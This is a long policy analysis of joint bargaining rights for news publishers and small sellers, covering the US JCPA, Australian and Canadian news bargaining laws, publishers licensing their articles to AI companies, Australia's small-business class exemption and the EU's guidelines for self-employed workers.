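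The bill's ban on retaliation might not have stopped Meta from carrying out its threat to drop news. The ban protected outlets from punishment for bargaining, but Peinert reads the bill as not requiring a platform to pay if it neither uses nor displays news. Meta could probably have dropped news from every publisher at once, as it later did in Canada.

Klobuchar and Kennedy reintroduced the bill in March 2023, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 14–7 that June (*Results of Executive Business Meeting*, 2023). Josh Hawley, a Republican who usually supported Klobuchar's bills against the technology companies, voted no. He had called the JCPA "pro-trust" the year before (The Hill, *Klobuchar pulls vote on bipartisan tech bill*). The full Senate never voted on the bill, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead from January 3, 2025. Nobody seems to have reintroduced it since.

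### The antimonopolist case

Peinert argues that publishers were asking for something the platforms already had. Google had made at least 270 acquisitions in 22 years and Facebook at least 97 in 18, and he calls the government's tolerance of these a "de facto antitrust exemption". Sanjukta Paul, who makes a similar argument about the firm exemption, also supported the bill. Consistent with her reading of the Sherman Act's history, she wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the bill "falls squarely within the American antitrust tradition" (Paul 2022). The bill also roughly fits the Open Markets Institute's view that Congress should extend exemptions to people without market power, although some likely participants were large companies.

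Paul had made a fuller case in 2019 with the economist Hal Singer, in reply to a professor who called the bill a license for news cartels. Paul and Singer point out that readers pay nothing to find news through Google or Facebook, so joint bargaining would change how publishers and platforms divide advertising revenue without raising prices for consumers. They expect publishers with more revenue to produce more and better reporting.

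This resembles the nurse example, in which joint bargaining raised both pay and employment, but the link to output is weaker. A bargained wage makes it cheaper for the hospital to hire one more nurse, whereas a payment from Google doesn't lower a newspaper's cost of hiring one more reporter unless the payment depends on hiring. The JCPA's 65 percent rule would have tied payments partly to hiring. The money might also keep a struggling paper open, which would preserve reporting that readers would otherwise lose.

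There is also a dispute about whether Google underpays at all. A witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee said the underpayment argument rests on the false premise that publishers have a right to decide who may link to their sites or preview them. If they have no such right, Google is not buying anything when it links. Singer, whom the publishers' trade group had retained by the time he testified in 2022, answered that Google underpays for access to the articles, before it copies or displays anything. Publishers can refuse that access, so his answer works for crawling, but it works less well for links that Facebook users post.

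Paul and Singer had some objections to the 2019 bill. It protected joint bargaining only if the talks directly concerned the quality of news or related matters, which small publishers could not afford to prove in court. Congress later dropped the requirement. They also wanted the largest newspapers included, since even the New York Times depended on Facebook, which could do without it. Congress instead excluded the largest newspapers, so the smaller ones could not have threatened Google with the loss of the country's best-known papers.

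### Google's critics on the other side

R Street Institute's *Advocates, Industry Urge Senate Judiciary to Halt Journalism Bill* lists an unusual group of opponents. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the digital rights group Public Knowledge signed the same letter as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies.

Several of them feared that the bill would make people pay for links. Public Knowledge's *Is the JCPA Coming Back?*, written around September 2025, warns that courts could read it as creating a new right in news that stops users from sharing articles freely. The bill's text makes this unlikely, because it required payment only for crawling and indexing by a few very large platforms and disclaimed any change to copyright law. Fight for the Future (2022), another digital rights group, said that even the Copyright Office had recommended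 against such an expansion of copyright. But the office had been studying new copyright protections for publishers, and Peinert says it told the bill's sponsors that the JCPA was a competition matter. Still, the critics had a point about the bill's effect, since a platform could have had to pay for uses that copyright law allows for free, and users would have found less news if publishers withheld their articles.

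The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had a better objection. It agreed that Google and Facebook had harmed journalism, but through their control of digital advertising, not through links. It preferred a bill that would have stopped any company with more than $20 billion a year in advertising revenue from owning more than one part of the ad business. That would have addressed the cause of the harm without creating a second cartel. But Congress did not pass that bill either, and breaking up a company takes years, during which a failing newspaper may close.

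The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, pointed out that Congress had already tried to rescue newspapers with an antitrust exemption in 1970, and expected the JCPA to increase consolidation.

### Are newspaper chains weak?

Free Press' *The JCPA* calls the bill "pro-cartel" and names Gannett, News Corp. and Sinclair as companies that could form cartels under it. Many journalists blame hedge funds, which own some of the other large chains, for cutting newsrooms to raise profits. The director of LION, an association of independent online publishers, told Poynter (2022) that half of its 400 digital startups were too small to join a group. The 2023 text would have admitted a small outlet with a nonprofit owner or a serial number, but new for-profit outlets might have had neither.

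A newspaper chain is weak against Google, which could drop all of its papers without losing much revenue, but strong against its own reporters and against advertisers in towns where it owns the only paper. If an exemption is meant to offset greater power, it should cover the chains and the New York Times. If it is meant to disperse power, it should exclude the chains, because they already set prices across hundreds of papers through common ownership and the bill would have let them coordinate with one another as well.

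Excluding the chains would have left independent papers with less bargaining power, however, because together they might supply too little of the news for Google to mind losing it. A cap on the owner's total size would have answered the critics but might have made the exemption useless.

Another approach would admit the chains but control how they spend the money. Public Knowledge reports discussions about requiring that 70 percent of the proceeds go to newsrooms, which might have won over the main journalists' union. Peinert proposed something similar. This is closer to Paul's idea that the public should get something in return for coordination rights. Such a requirement would be hard to enforce, though, because a chain could pay its existing reporters with Google's money and give its owners what it had been spending on them. A rule that required publishers to increase their spending on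 journalists would work better.

### What states have done since

Some state legislators have proposed their own laws to make platforms pay for news. A 2025 Illinois bill, the *Journalism Preservation Act*, would charge platforms a fee based on how often they link to or display news to people in Illinois. A 2025 New York Assembly bill would give publishers a percentage of a platform's advertising revenue, set by final-offer arbitration. California considered two such bills in 2024, but Governor Newsom shelved them in favor of a fund that Google and the state would both pay into.

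Subsidies have gone further. In September 2026 Newsom signed a tax credit for journalism jobs (News/Media Alliance, *CA Governor Newsom Signs Nation-Leading, 'News Neutral' Journalism Tax Credit Bill*, 2026). Six states directed more than $80 million to local news in 2026 (Pearce, *Local News is Disappearing. Here's How State Lawmakers Can Help in 2027*, 2026). A subsidy needs no antitrust exemption, because publishers don't have to agree on anything, and a state can tie it to jobs more tightly than the JCPA did. But taxpayers bear the cost, and a subsidy doesn't change the publishers' bargaining position against Google.

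### Bargaining with AI companies

Publishers now also want AI companies to pay them for training models on their articles and for showing the contents in chatbots' answers. Some supporters have argued since 2024 that the JCPA would cover this. The bill defined platforms to include digital assistants that access news and display it or direct users to it. A chatbot that answers questions about current events would probably qualify if it had enough users, and its owner would then have to negotiate with publishers over crawling. A company that trained a model on articles but never displayed news or directed users to it would probably fall outside the definition.

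Public Knowledge rejects the idea that the bill should cover AI training. It notes that the first two court rulings in copyright suits against AI companies found training to be fair use, which needs no permission, at least in the circumstances of those cases. If a company already has lawful copies of old articles and can train on them without permission, publishers have little left to withhold and therefore little bargaining power over training.

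Publishers have more leverage over current news. The training data of a model trained last year doesn't cover this morning's council meeting, so a chatbot has to fetch an article to report on it, and the publisher can block it from doing so. Blocking Google is harder, because publishers that want readers from its search engine have to let it crawl their sites. In the government's antitrust case over search, the judge declined to require Google to let publishers opt out of AI crawling. Public Knowledge wants Congress to require dominant companies to separate their AI crawlers from their search crawlers, which would help each publisher bargain on its own.

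Publishers can already do some things together without an antitrust exemption. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court considered blanket licenses, which let a broadcaster perform the songs of thousands of composers for one fee. The composers were literally fixing a price, but the Court applied the rule of reason because it was impractical for a broadcaster to negotiate with every composer and the license was in effect a new product. The composers also remained free to sell their songs separately.

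The same reasoning could apply to news. Suppose 5,000 small publishers each have articles worth $2,000 a year to an AI company, and negotiating with each publisher costs $3,000. The company won't sign separate contracts, but it might buy one license to all the articles for close to $10 million. The RSL Collective, which launched in 2025, offers publishers this kind of joint licensing.

A collective like this saves negotiating costs but adds little bargaining power. If its price is too high, the AI company can sign separately with the few members whose articles it most wants. The members could prevent that by agreeing to sell only through the collective, or to block the company's crawlers until it paid. Either agreement would weaken their defense under *Broadcast Music*, and the second would look much like the trial lawyers' boycott. Even the composers' two main organizations have operated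 for decades under court orders that limit what they can do and let a judge set their fees.

The Protect Working Musicians Act, which Representative Deborah Ross introduced in 2023, would remove part of this obstacle for musicians by letting independent artists and small labels negotiate jointly with large streaming services and developers of generative AI. It defines weaker market participants more narrowly than the JCPA does, since it excludes the major record labels, which already negotiate on behalf of thousands of artists. Congress has not passed it.

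Public Knowledge suggests extended collective licensing as a compromise. The Nordic countries have used this system for decades. It lets an organization that represents many publishers license the work of all similar publishers, except those that opt out. An AI company can license all this work in one purchase, and a small outlet gets paid without hiring a lawyer. Congress would have to authorize the system, because a private organization can't otherwise license the work of publishers that never joined. Congress would also have to decide who sets the fee, since an organization that licensed nearly all American news could charge far more than the competitive price.

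## News bargaining laws in practice: Australia and Canada

Unlike Congress, Australia and Canada passed laws that let publishers bargain jointly with large platforms. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 and Canada's Online News Act of 2023 both send failed talks to final-offer arbitration, but no case has reached an arbitrator under either law. Google chose to pay in both countries. Meta paid in Australia for about three years and then stopped, and it has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023.

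### Australia's unused threat

The Australian code applied only to platforms that the treasurer, the country's finance minister, chose to designate. A designated platform would have had to bargain with any eligible publisher, alone or in a group, and to accept an arbitrator's decision if they could not agree. Facebook blocked news across Australia in February 2021, days before parliament passed the code. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amendments. These required the treasurer to consider the deals a platform had already made with publishers, and to give a month's notice before designating it.

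Google and Facebook could therefore avoid the code by signing enough deals, and they did. A Treasury review in 2022 counted more than 30 agreements, and no treasurer designated either company. The terms are secret, but Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator when it designed the code, put the deals' value at more than A$200 million a year.

Most of the money reportedly went to large groups such as News Corp, Nine and Seven West Media, which negotiated for themselves. Some small publishers bargained together. Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspapers, got the regulator's permission to negotiate for its members and reached deals with both Google and Facebook. About two dozen small outlets, organized by a charitable foundation, reached a deal with Google. But Facebook turned away SBS, a public broadcaster, and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics.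 Neither could demand arbitration unless the treasurer designated Facebook, and the treasurer was unlikely to do that over two outlets when the biggest publishers were content.

Australia is therefore a weaker test of joint bargaining than it first appears, because the threat of designation made the platforms negotiate, and the largest publishers did not need to bargain jointly to benefit from that threat.

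The threat of designation lost its force in March 2024, when Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. The government could have designated Meta, but the code covered only platforms that carried news, and Meta could have avoided it by blocking news in Australia, as it had been doing in Canada for seven months.

### The most a platform will pay

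Joint bargaining works only if the other side loses something by walking away. Suppose news adds $50 million a year to a search engine's earnings, and 100 similar publishers supply it. If one publisher leaves, most readers click on another paper's article, and the search engine loses only $100,000. It will pay that publisher no more than $100,000, so 100 separate negotiations can bring in at most $10 million. If all 100 threaten to leave together, the search engine could lose the whole $50 million and would pay up to that amount to keep them.

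Publishers can get at most $50 million by bargaining jointly, up from $10 million by bargaining separately. If they hold out for $60 million, or an arbitrator awards it to them, the search engine will be $10 million better off without news.

Now suppose a social network earns only $5 million a year from news, because its users mostly come to see friends and videos. The table compares the two companies, assuming that losing a single publisher would cost the social network $10,000.

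| | Search engine | Social network |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from carrying news | $50 million | $5 million |
| Most it would pay 100 publishers separately | $10 million | $1 million |
| Most it would pay them jointly | $50 million | $5 million |
| Response to an arbitrator's award of $20 million | Pays | Drops news |

These are upper limits, and publishers may get much less because they also lose if the talks fail. Say the search engine sends them readers worth $80 million a year. A deal then creates $130 million, or $65 million each if split equally. The publishers already get $80 million from the readers, so they would have to pay the search engine $15 million. Google and Meta make roughly this argument when they say that publishers gain more from links than the platforms do. An arbitrator who ignores the value of the readers, as the American bill would have required, could still award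 publishers a large payment. But the platform will pay no more than the $50 million unless the law stops it from leaving.

The same limit applies to workers, but it rarely constrains them as much as it does newspapers. Facebook can operate without newspapers, but a hospital can't open without nurses, and Uber can't carry passengers without drivers, at least where it has no driverless cars.

### Canada's law and Google's payment

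Under Canada's Online News Act, the largest platforms that make news available must bargain with Canadian news businesses, which may bargain collectively. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the country's broadcasting regulator, oversees the process and can exempt a platform whose existing voluntary agreements meet the Act's requirements.

Google had threatened to remove links to Canadian news, but it settled with the government in November 2023. According to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and in October 2024 the CRTC exempted it from mandatory bargaining for five years. The money goes to the Canadian Journalism Collective, a nonprofit created to distribute it.

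Google and the government negotiated the sum. Publishers had the right to bargain as a group but never did so over this sum, and Google was paying partly to avoid such bargaining. Google also got a fixed bill, whereas the cost of bargaining and arbitration with hundreds of publishers was unpredictable.

The collective has spread the money widely. *Audit Reveals $60M in Google News Funds Paid Before Checks Were Done* (Quintet, 2026) describes an audit that the CRTC released in October. In the first year, 445 news businesses received C$96.7 million, an average of about C$217,000 each. Publishers got C$60.7 million. Private broadcasters got C$29.2 million and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, got C$6.9 million, because the rules cap their shares at 30 and 7 percent, respectively. An outlet's payment depends on the hours worked by journalists it employs, which ties the money to newsrooms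 more closely than the American bill would have but leaves out freelancers.

Verification was poor at first. To get money out quickly, the collective sent each outlet 60 percent of its expected payment before checking its claims. Some outlets turned out to be ineligible or to have overstated their staff, and the collective has been trying to recover the overpayments. The audit does not include the amount recovered or written off.

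### What Meta's block did to news outlets

By August 9, 2023, Meta had removed all news, including foreign news, from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. Broadcasters and newspapers complained to the competition authorities that Meta was abusing its dominant position, in effect asking the government to treat the removal as illegal.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, was already collecting Facebook data when the block began. *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared activity on the Facebook pages of 987 Canadian news outlets before and after August 9, 2023, using posts from June to December. National outlets lost about 64 percent of their engagement, meaning reactions, comments and shares. Local outlets lost about 85 percent, and almost half of them stopped posting on Facebook.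 National outlets probably kept more because some had readers abroad, who could still see their posts.

A year into Meta's news block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared about four weeks of posts on five social networks in mid-2023 with the same weeks in 2024. Canadian outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and 43 percent across all five networks. Engagement rose by 24 percent on TikTok but fell by 22 percent on YouTube, so outlets recovered little of the loss. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media before the block, 212 had stopped posting on every platform.

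Those figures are little help in judging whether outlets lost readers or money overall, since an outlet can leave social media and keep publishing. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* criticizes the one-year study for giving no data on how outlets' own websites and apps had fared. The available evidence on money is anecdotal but points to losses. Patterson (2024) interviewed Canadian publishers who reported lower traffic and revenue. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, quotes the October audit's statement that some recipients of Google's money "made more money before the removal of news". The law seems to have left at least those outlets worse off.

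### What it did to readers and to Facebook

Only 22 percent of the 1,463 Canadian adults the Observatory surveyed in July 2024 knew about the block. Seventy percent of Facebook's users said they still got or shared news there. People also didn't seem to look for news elsewhere, since engagement with news outlets on other platforms and with politicians' accounts stayed about the same. The Observatory estimated that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news posts a day on Facebook and Instagram, but this number is very rough because it comes from multiplying lost engagement by the number of views per reaction in American studies.

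The best evidence on Meta's own traffic comes from Parker and colleagues' study of 589 public Facebook groups about politics or local communities, all of which had shared more than ten Canadian news links in the two months before the block. The groups posted as much after the block as before and drew as many reactions per post, though they should have become less active if news mattered to Facebook. In a sample of 60 groups, the number of people posting each week did not change significantly either. Links to known misinformation sites did not replace the news links. Their share of links in the political groups was 2.8 percent before the block and 1.4 percent after it.

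One reason is that news never entirely left Facebook. Members posted screenshots of articles, which Meta's block did not catch. The number of screenshots tripled within four months, and in the political groups they attracted as much engagement as news links had before. Meta kept the discussion that journalism generates while sending publishers almost no readers. The study therefore measures what Facebook lost by dropping links to news, which was apparently very little, and not what it would lose if news disappeared completely. It also has no data on advertising revenue or time spent on Facebook.

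Publishers could not have prevented this by bargaining harder. Their threat was to withhold articles, and Meta had already removed them.

### How much is news worth to a platform?

Estimates of what platforms owe publishers differ widely. In 2023 the economists Patrick Holder and Haaris Mateen and two coauthors estimated that Google and Facebook owed American publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year, including $1.9 billion from Facebook. They assumed that a fair agreement would split the value of news equally between the platform and publishers.

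Google estimates that news adds almost nothing to its advertising revenue. For about two and a half months in late 2024 and early 2025, it hid European news from 1 percent of its users in eight European Union countries. Google reported that these users' searches fell by 0.8 percent, with no measurable effect on its advertising revenue. Google had an obvious interest in that result, and a short test on a small share of users can't show whether people would eventually switch to a search engine that did carry news.

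The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose people spend a tenth of their time on Facebook reading news. A publisher could credit news with a tenth of Facebook's revenue, and may reasonably think Facebook ought to pay that much. But if people would spend most of that time watching videos on Facebook once the news was gone, Facebook would lose much less than a tenth of its revenue by dropping news. If Facebook is free to drop news, it won't pay more than it would lose by doing so.

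Meta's conduct suggests that it places a low value on news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) followed 40 American news organizations and found that reactions to their posts dropped sharply after Facebook changed its algorithm to show less news. No American law required Facebook to pay for news at the time, so the company presumably thought that other posts would serve it better.

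Canadian officials estimated in 2023 that their draft rules would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million. They based these amounts on the companies' revenue, not on what either company earned from news. Google negotiated its bill down to C$100 million and paid, while Meta refused. Google's payment suggests that dropping news from search would have cost it at least C$100 million a year, counting the anger of users and politicians as well as lost advertising. That is hard to reconcile with its European test unless the costs of that anger are large.

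Meta might have left Canada's news market even if news were worth more than C$62 million a year to it there, because giving in would have encouraged other countries to pass similar laws. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence that news is worth little to it than it looks. Still, Meta has blocked news in Canada for more than three years, and its Canadian users have given it little reason to stop.

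### Canada at the end of 2026

Neither the Act nor the block had changed by early December 2026. Google Search remains the only platform the CRTC regulates under the Act. A group of independent television stations has asked the CRTC to force Meta to bargain, arguing that their news still appears on Facebook and Instagram. The Observatory had suggested in 2024 that screenshots and other workarounds might bring Meta back under the Act. Meta says the Act does not apply to it, and it did not respond to the stations' application. The application had been waiting for 290 days by November 21, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026), a post on a Canadian media policy blog.

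A deal may end the block before the CRTC rules. *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) cites a Politico report, based on an unnamed official, that Meta offered to restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption like Google's. The offer was part of trade talks with the United States, which had complained about the Act. Meta and the Canadian government were reportedly close to a deal when Canada ended those talks in August. According to *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026), Meta's policy director for Canada said in early November that she hoped to have news back by the end of the year. The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss the possible deal.

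The commercial deals would reportedly cover the use of articles in Meta's AI products. Howardalaw objects that Meta would choose which publishers to pay and largely dictate the price, as it did before the Act. Publishers would then lose what joint bargaining was supposed to give them. Unifor, a union that represents media workers, urged Miller to reject any such deal unless Meta compensated publishers fairly. Its December 2 letter, *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), calls anything below Google's C$100 million a year "a step backwards".

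The government's bargaining position is weak, though, because each month of the block hurts publishers more than it hurts Meta, and Canada also wants other things from the United States. Meanwhile, taxpayers are replacing some of the money platforms were meant to provide. Geist, a longtime critic of the Act, counts about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news in the 2026 federal budget, including roughly half a billion in tax credits for employing journalists.

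Even Google's payments are secure only until its exemption ends in 2029. Google is replacing lists of links with AI-written answers, so by then it may have less to lose by dropping links to news. A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the Act to cover AI.

### Australia makes it costly to walk away

Australia's second law, the News Bargaining Incentive, puts a 2.5 percent levy on a platform's Australian advertising revenue, whether or not the platform carries news. Parliament passed it on August 20, 2026. According to *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026), it covers large search and social media services with more than A$250 million a year in such revenue. A platform can reduce or eliminate the levy by signing deals with at least eight Australian news businesses. Each dollar it pays cuts the levy by A$1.50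 if the publisher is large and by A$2 if the publisher is small or medium-sized. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the total levy.

In the earlier example, the social network would pay publishers at most the $5 million it earned from news. If it faced a $25 million levy that only deals with publishers could remove, it would pay up to $30 million, because refusing would cost it both the levy and the $5 million. The arbitrator's $20 million award, which led it to drop news before, would now be worth paying.

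Australia's law lets platforms avoid the levy by paying publishers a smaller amount. A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$25 million. It could avoid this by paying large publishers about A$16.7 million, or smaller ones A$12.5 million, provided it spread the money over enough deals.

The discount gives publishers a new reason to bargain as a group. The government distributes any levy it collects to news outlets, so if every publisher refused to sign, they would share up to A$25 million, compared with A$12.5 million to A$16.7 million from deals. But a publisher that refuses alone could get nothing, because the others' deals may reduce the levy to zero. Each publisher therefore has a reason to accept a poor offer. As a group, they could refuse any package worth less than the levy.

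Large publishers influenced how the levy money would be divided. The government planned to lower the limit on any one outlet's share of a platform's payment from 25 percent to 17 percent. It restored the higher limit after Nine and News Corp objected that the change undervalued companies that employ the most journalists, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) reports that the final law also gives extra weight to regional journalists and smaller publishers, and offers grants to outlets with less than A$150,000 in annual revenue. The law does not cover AI platforms.

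Meta calls the levy a discriminatory tax with "no credible connection to news", according to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026). Meta is largely right about the connection, since a platform would owe the same amount if its users never saw a news story. The government had to separate the levy from news because Meta could otherwise avoid paying by dropping news. The levy therefore no longer depends on the claim that platforms underpay for articles, which was the original reason for letting publishers bargain together. If news is worth as little to Meta as the Canadian evidence suggests, most of what Australian publishers get from Meta will be a subsidy, and the case for the law will rest on journalism's value to the public.

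## Rules that define the weak: Australia's small-business exemption and the European Union's guidelines

Since June 2021, almost any small business in Australia has been free to join others in bargaining with a customer or supplier. The small Australian publishers that bargained with Google through a charitable foundation used this general exemption. In 2022, the European Union adopted a narrower policy for people who work for themselves. Both policies define who is weak enough to coordinate, using tests that a courier or a farmer can apply without a lawyer. Australia's test depends mainly on the size of those who coordinate, while the EU's depends mainly on whom they bargain with.

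The United States has no general rule of either kind. In *Coordination Rights and Competition Law*, Foster and Thelen use Sanjukta Paul's framework to compare EU and American law. They find that EU law gives small firms and workers more room to coordinate and restrains dominant companies more tightly, which is roughly the combination neo-Brandeisians want.

### Australia's turnover ceiling

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) could already approve joint bargaining case by case. A group could apply for authorisation, which costs A$7,500 and can take six months, or lodge a notification, which costs A$1,000 and takes effect after 14 days unless the ACCC objects. The ACCC considered 215 such cases between 2007 and 2019, and only 12 ended in a refusal, revocation or withdrawal, according to its *Explanatory Statement* (2020) for the new exemption. It concluded that small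 businesses bargaining together rarely harm competition, so most of them should not have to apply.

Under the exemption, a business does not have to apply for approval. It qualifies if it reasonably believes that its turnover was under A$10 million in the financial year before it joined the group. It must include the turnover of companies it controls and companies that control it, so a large chain cannot qualify through its small branches, which the American news bill would have allowed. The ACCC took the A$10 million limit from the tax rules for small businesses, and about 98.5 percent of Australian businesses fall below it.

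Franchisees of any size can bargain collectively with their franchisor, and fuel retailers of any size can do the same with a wholesaler whose marketing system they follow. The ACCC reasoned that these businesses are usually in a weak bargaining position because the other side controls much of their daily operation. A car dealer with A$80 million in sales can therefore join other dealers of the same brand to bargain with the manufacturer, but not to bargain with an electricity company.

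A group starts by sending the ACCC a one-page notice describing its members, the businesses it wants to bargain with and the subject of the talks. Protection is free and begins immediately. The group must also give those businesses a copy of the notice when it first contacts them. The description of members can be very general, and one notice from November 2025 describes them only as "A group of electricians in New South Wales". New members can then join without more paperwork, but the ACCC cannot tell how many members the group has. The ACCC also does not review the contracts, whereas California's labor board will review drivers' contracts.

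The ACCC's *Collective bargaining class exemption Guidelines* (2021) and the explanatory statement set several limits:

- Members may not agree to withhold their business until the other side accepts their terms. The ACCC calls this a collective boycott, and it requires separate permission.
- The other side can refuse to deal with the group and negotiate with each member alone.
- Members may share only the information they reasonably need for the talks. Shops that buy electricity together can compare how much power they use, but not the prices they plan to charge their own customers.
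- The exemption does not cover joint bargaining with households, so piano teachers could not use it to agree on what to charge parents.

### Who has used it

By April 2026, the register on the ACCC's *Collective bargaining class exemption* page listed 149 notices, or about 30 a year, compared with about 17 cases a year under the two older procedures combined. Some groups have lodged several notices, so the number of new groups has probably grown less than the yearly total.

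About 40 of the notices came from groups of doctors, many of them anaesthetists. Others came from car dealers, chicken growers, drivers who deliver concrete for the building-materials company Boral, and couriers in South Australia who drive their own vehicles for Toll IPEC. The FTC has prosecuted American doctors for bargaining together, which Australian doctors can do by filling in a form.

The register does not show whether anyone got better terms. Farmers' experience suggests that the exemption suits some sellers much better than others. The NFF Horticulture Council's *New class exemptions for collaborative activities* (2025), a submission from the growers' lobby, found only six notices from an industry of more than 16,000 businesses. Most of these groups had a known buyer, such as Tasmania's pea and potato processors, and many of their members farmed near one another.

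### Bargaining without a threat

Hardy and McCrystal (2020), in *Bargaining in a Vacuum?*, predicted that the exemption would often achieve little because the other side can refuse to bargain. They cite freelance journalists whose union asked the ACCC in 2010 for permission to bargain with large publishers. The publishers said in advance that they would refuse. The ACCC granted permission but did not allow a boycott, and the journalists gained nothing.

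The ACCC concedes in its guidelines that bargaining without a boycott "can be ineffective where the target business refuses to negotiate". Members who must keep supplying that business cannot penalise it for refusing, although they can still save time and share a lawyer. The ACCC justified the exemption largely by these savings, not by a need to shift bargaining power.

A group can ask for permission to boycott, but it must wait 60 days under the faster procedure, and the ACCC can stop a boycott that seriously harms the public. Groups have rarely received permission. In 2005 the ACCC authorised a boycott by chicken growers, who had sunk their money into sheds and could not easily leave the business, but a tribunal overturned the decision. Hardy and McCrystal add that the law does not protect members from retaliation. A supermarket could drop a grower for joining a group without breaking any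 rule in the exemption.

### The European Union's guidelines

Article 101 of the EU's governing treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, much as section 1 does in the United States. In *Albany* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban does not apply to agreements between employers and workers on pay and conditions. Self-employed people normally count as businesses, so the ruling did not protect them. *FNV Kunsten* (2014) concerned self-employed musicians who filled in for members of Dutch orchestras. In that case, the Court extended the protection to the "false self-employed", meaning people who work under a company's direction, form part of its business and do not share its commercial risks.

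Few people could be sure they met that description until a court or an official examined their case. Social Europe's *Collective bargaining rights for platform workers* criticizes the Danish competition authority for treating even self-employed domestic workers as businesses.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) were meant to reduce this uncertainty. They cover "solo self-employed" people, who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labor. A musician may bring an instrument and a cleaner may bring supplies, but a person who rents out apartments or resells car parts does not qualify. In the Commission's view, Article 101 does not apply to agreements on working conditions by three groups:

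- people who earn at least half of their work income from one buyer, averaged over one or two years
- people who do the same or similar work as the buyer's employees, alongside them and under the buyer's direction
- people who work through a digital platform that organizes their work, such as a ride-hailing app, though not a website that only lists local plumbers

For everyone else, the Commission will not act against an agreement if the buyer has at least 10 staff, or has annual turnover or a balance sheet total above €2 million. Buyers who negotiate together count as one. In the Commission's example, self-employed technicians work for three garages with turnovers of €700,000, €1 million and €500,000. No garage meets the test alone, but their combined turnover is €2.2 million, so the technicians can safely bargain with all three at once. The Commission also will not act against agreements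 with buyers who represent a whole industry, or agreements that national or EU law permits for social reasons. Freelance journalists, for instance, can negotiate royalties together under EU copyright law.

The agreement must concern working conditions. Drivers and ride-hailing companies can agree that drivers get €10 a ride, but the companies cannot agree to charge passengers at least €10. Delivery platforms cannot use a deal with their riders to divide a city among themselves. If riders agree privately to limit how many deliveries each makes, the guidelines do not protect them.

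### Outside the law, or only left alone

An agreement outside Article 101 is lawful no matter who objects, so a national authority could not punish the people who made it, and a buyer could not use Article 101 to sue them. If the Commission only promises not to act, a national court could still find the agreement illegal. Couriers who rely on that promise are in much the same position as American contractors who rely on the FTC's 2025 statement.

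Both parts of the guidelines depend on the Court of Justice, which can reject the Commission's reading of the treaty. The Court does not appear to have ruled on them yet. *Competition and Self-Employed Workers in Europe* (Cordella, 2026), a critical analysis accepted for publication in June 2026, still treats *FNV Kunsten* as the ruling that set the limits. It is hard to say how many people have used the guidelines, because nobody has to file a notice. The Commission plans to review them by 2030, the year Australia's exemption expires unless the ACCC renews it.

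### Forty couriers

Suppose forty self-employed couriers in one city each earn about €30,000 a year, all of it through one large delivery platform, and want a higher fee per delivery. In Australia, each would be far below the ceiling, so they could submit their notice and start talks the same day. In the EU, they would fall outside Article 101 because they work through a platform, and their dependence on one buyer would also be enough to qualify them.

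Suppose the couriers deliver directly for several restaurants and want to bargain with one that has seven staff and a turnover of €900,000. The result in Australia is the same, because the size of the other side does not matter there. In the EU, the restaurant is too small to meet the buyer test. The couriers would be protected only if they worked alongside couriers employed by the restaurant, or if each earned half of their income there, which is unlikely with forty couriers and one small restaurant. Otherwise the Commission would judge the agreement on its facts. If two similar restaurants joined the talks, their combined turnover of €2.7 million would meet the buyer test, and the Commission would not intervene.

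The EU's result fits the principle of offsetting greater power, since forty couriers may well be stronger than one small restaurant. Australia's result fits the principle of dispersing power, which lets small sellers combine whatever the size of the buyer. But Australia also lets the restaurant leave the talks and forbids the couriers to stop work together, so the restaurant has little to fear from them.

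The EU guidelines also give the platform little reason to fear a strike. They do not mention strikes. They protect coordination that is "necessary and proportionate" to the negotiations, and couriers who stopped work would have to argue that their strike met that description.

### Where the tests misfire

The table applies both sets of rules to the couriers and to some harder cases.

| Sellers and buyer | Australia's exemption | EU guidelines |
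|---|---|---|
| Forty couriers and a large platform | Protected | Outside Article 101 |
| Forty couriers and a small restaurant | Protected | Usually no assurance |
| A town's only five anaesthetists and its hospital | Protected | Commission will not act |
| Fruit growers with A$15 million in turnover and a supermarket chain | Not protected | Do not apply |
| Large car dealers and their manufacturer | Protected | Do not apply |

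Five anaesthetists at a hospital in the Australian city of Bendigo have lodged a notice. If a town had only five anaesthetists, its hospital could not operate without them, but each could still have a turnover well under A$10 million. The ACCC asked the public about capping a group's market share but decided against it, because it wanted a test that businesses could apply to themselves, and most know their turnover but not their market share. It can withdraw protection from a group that substantially reduces competition without a net benefit to the public, but the withdrawal doesn't apply to past conduct.

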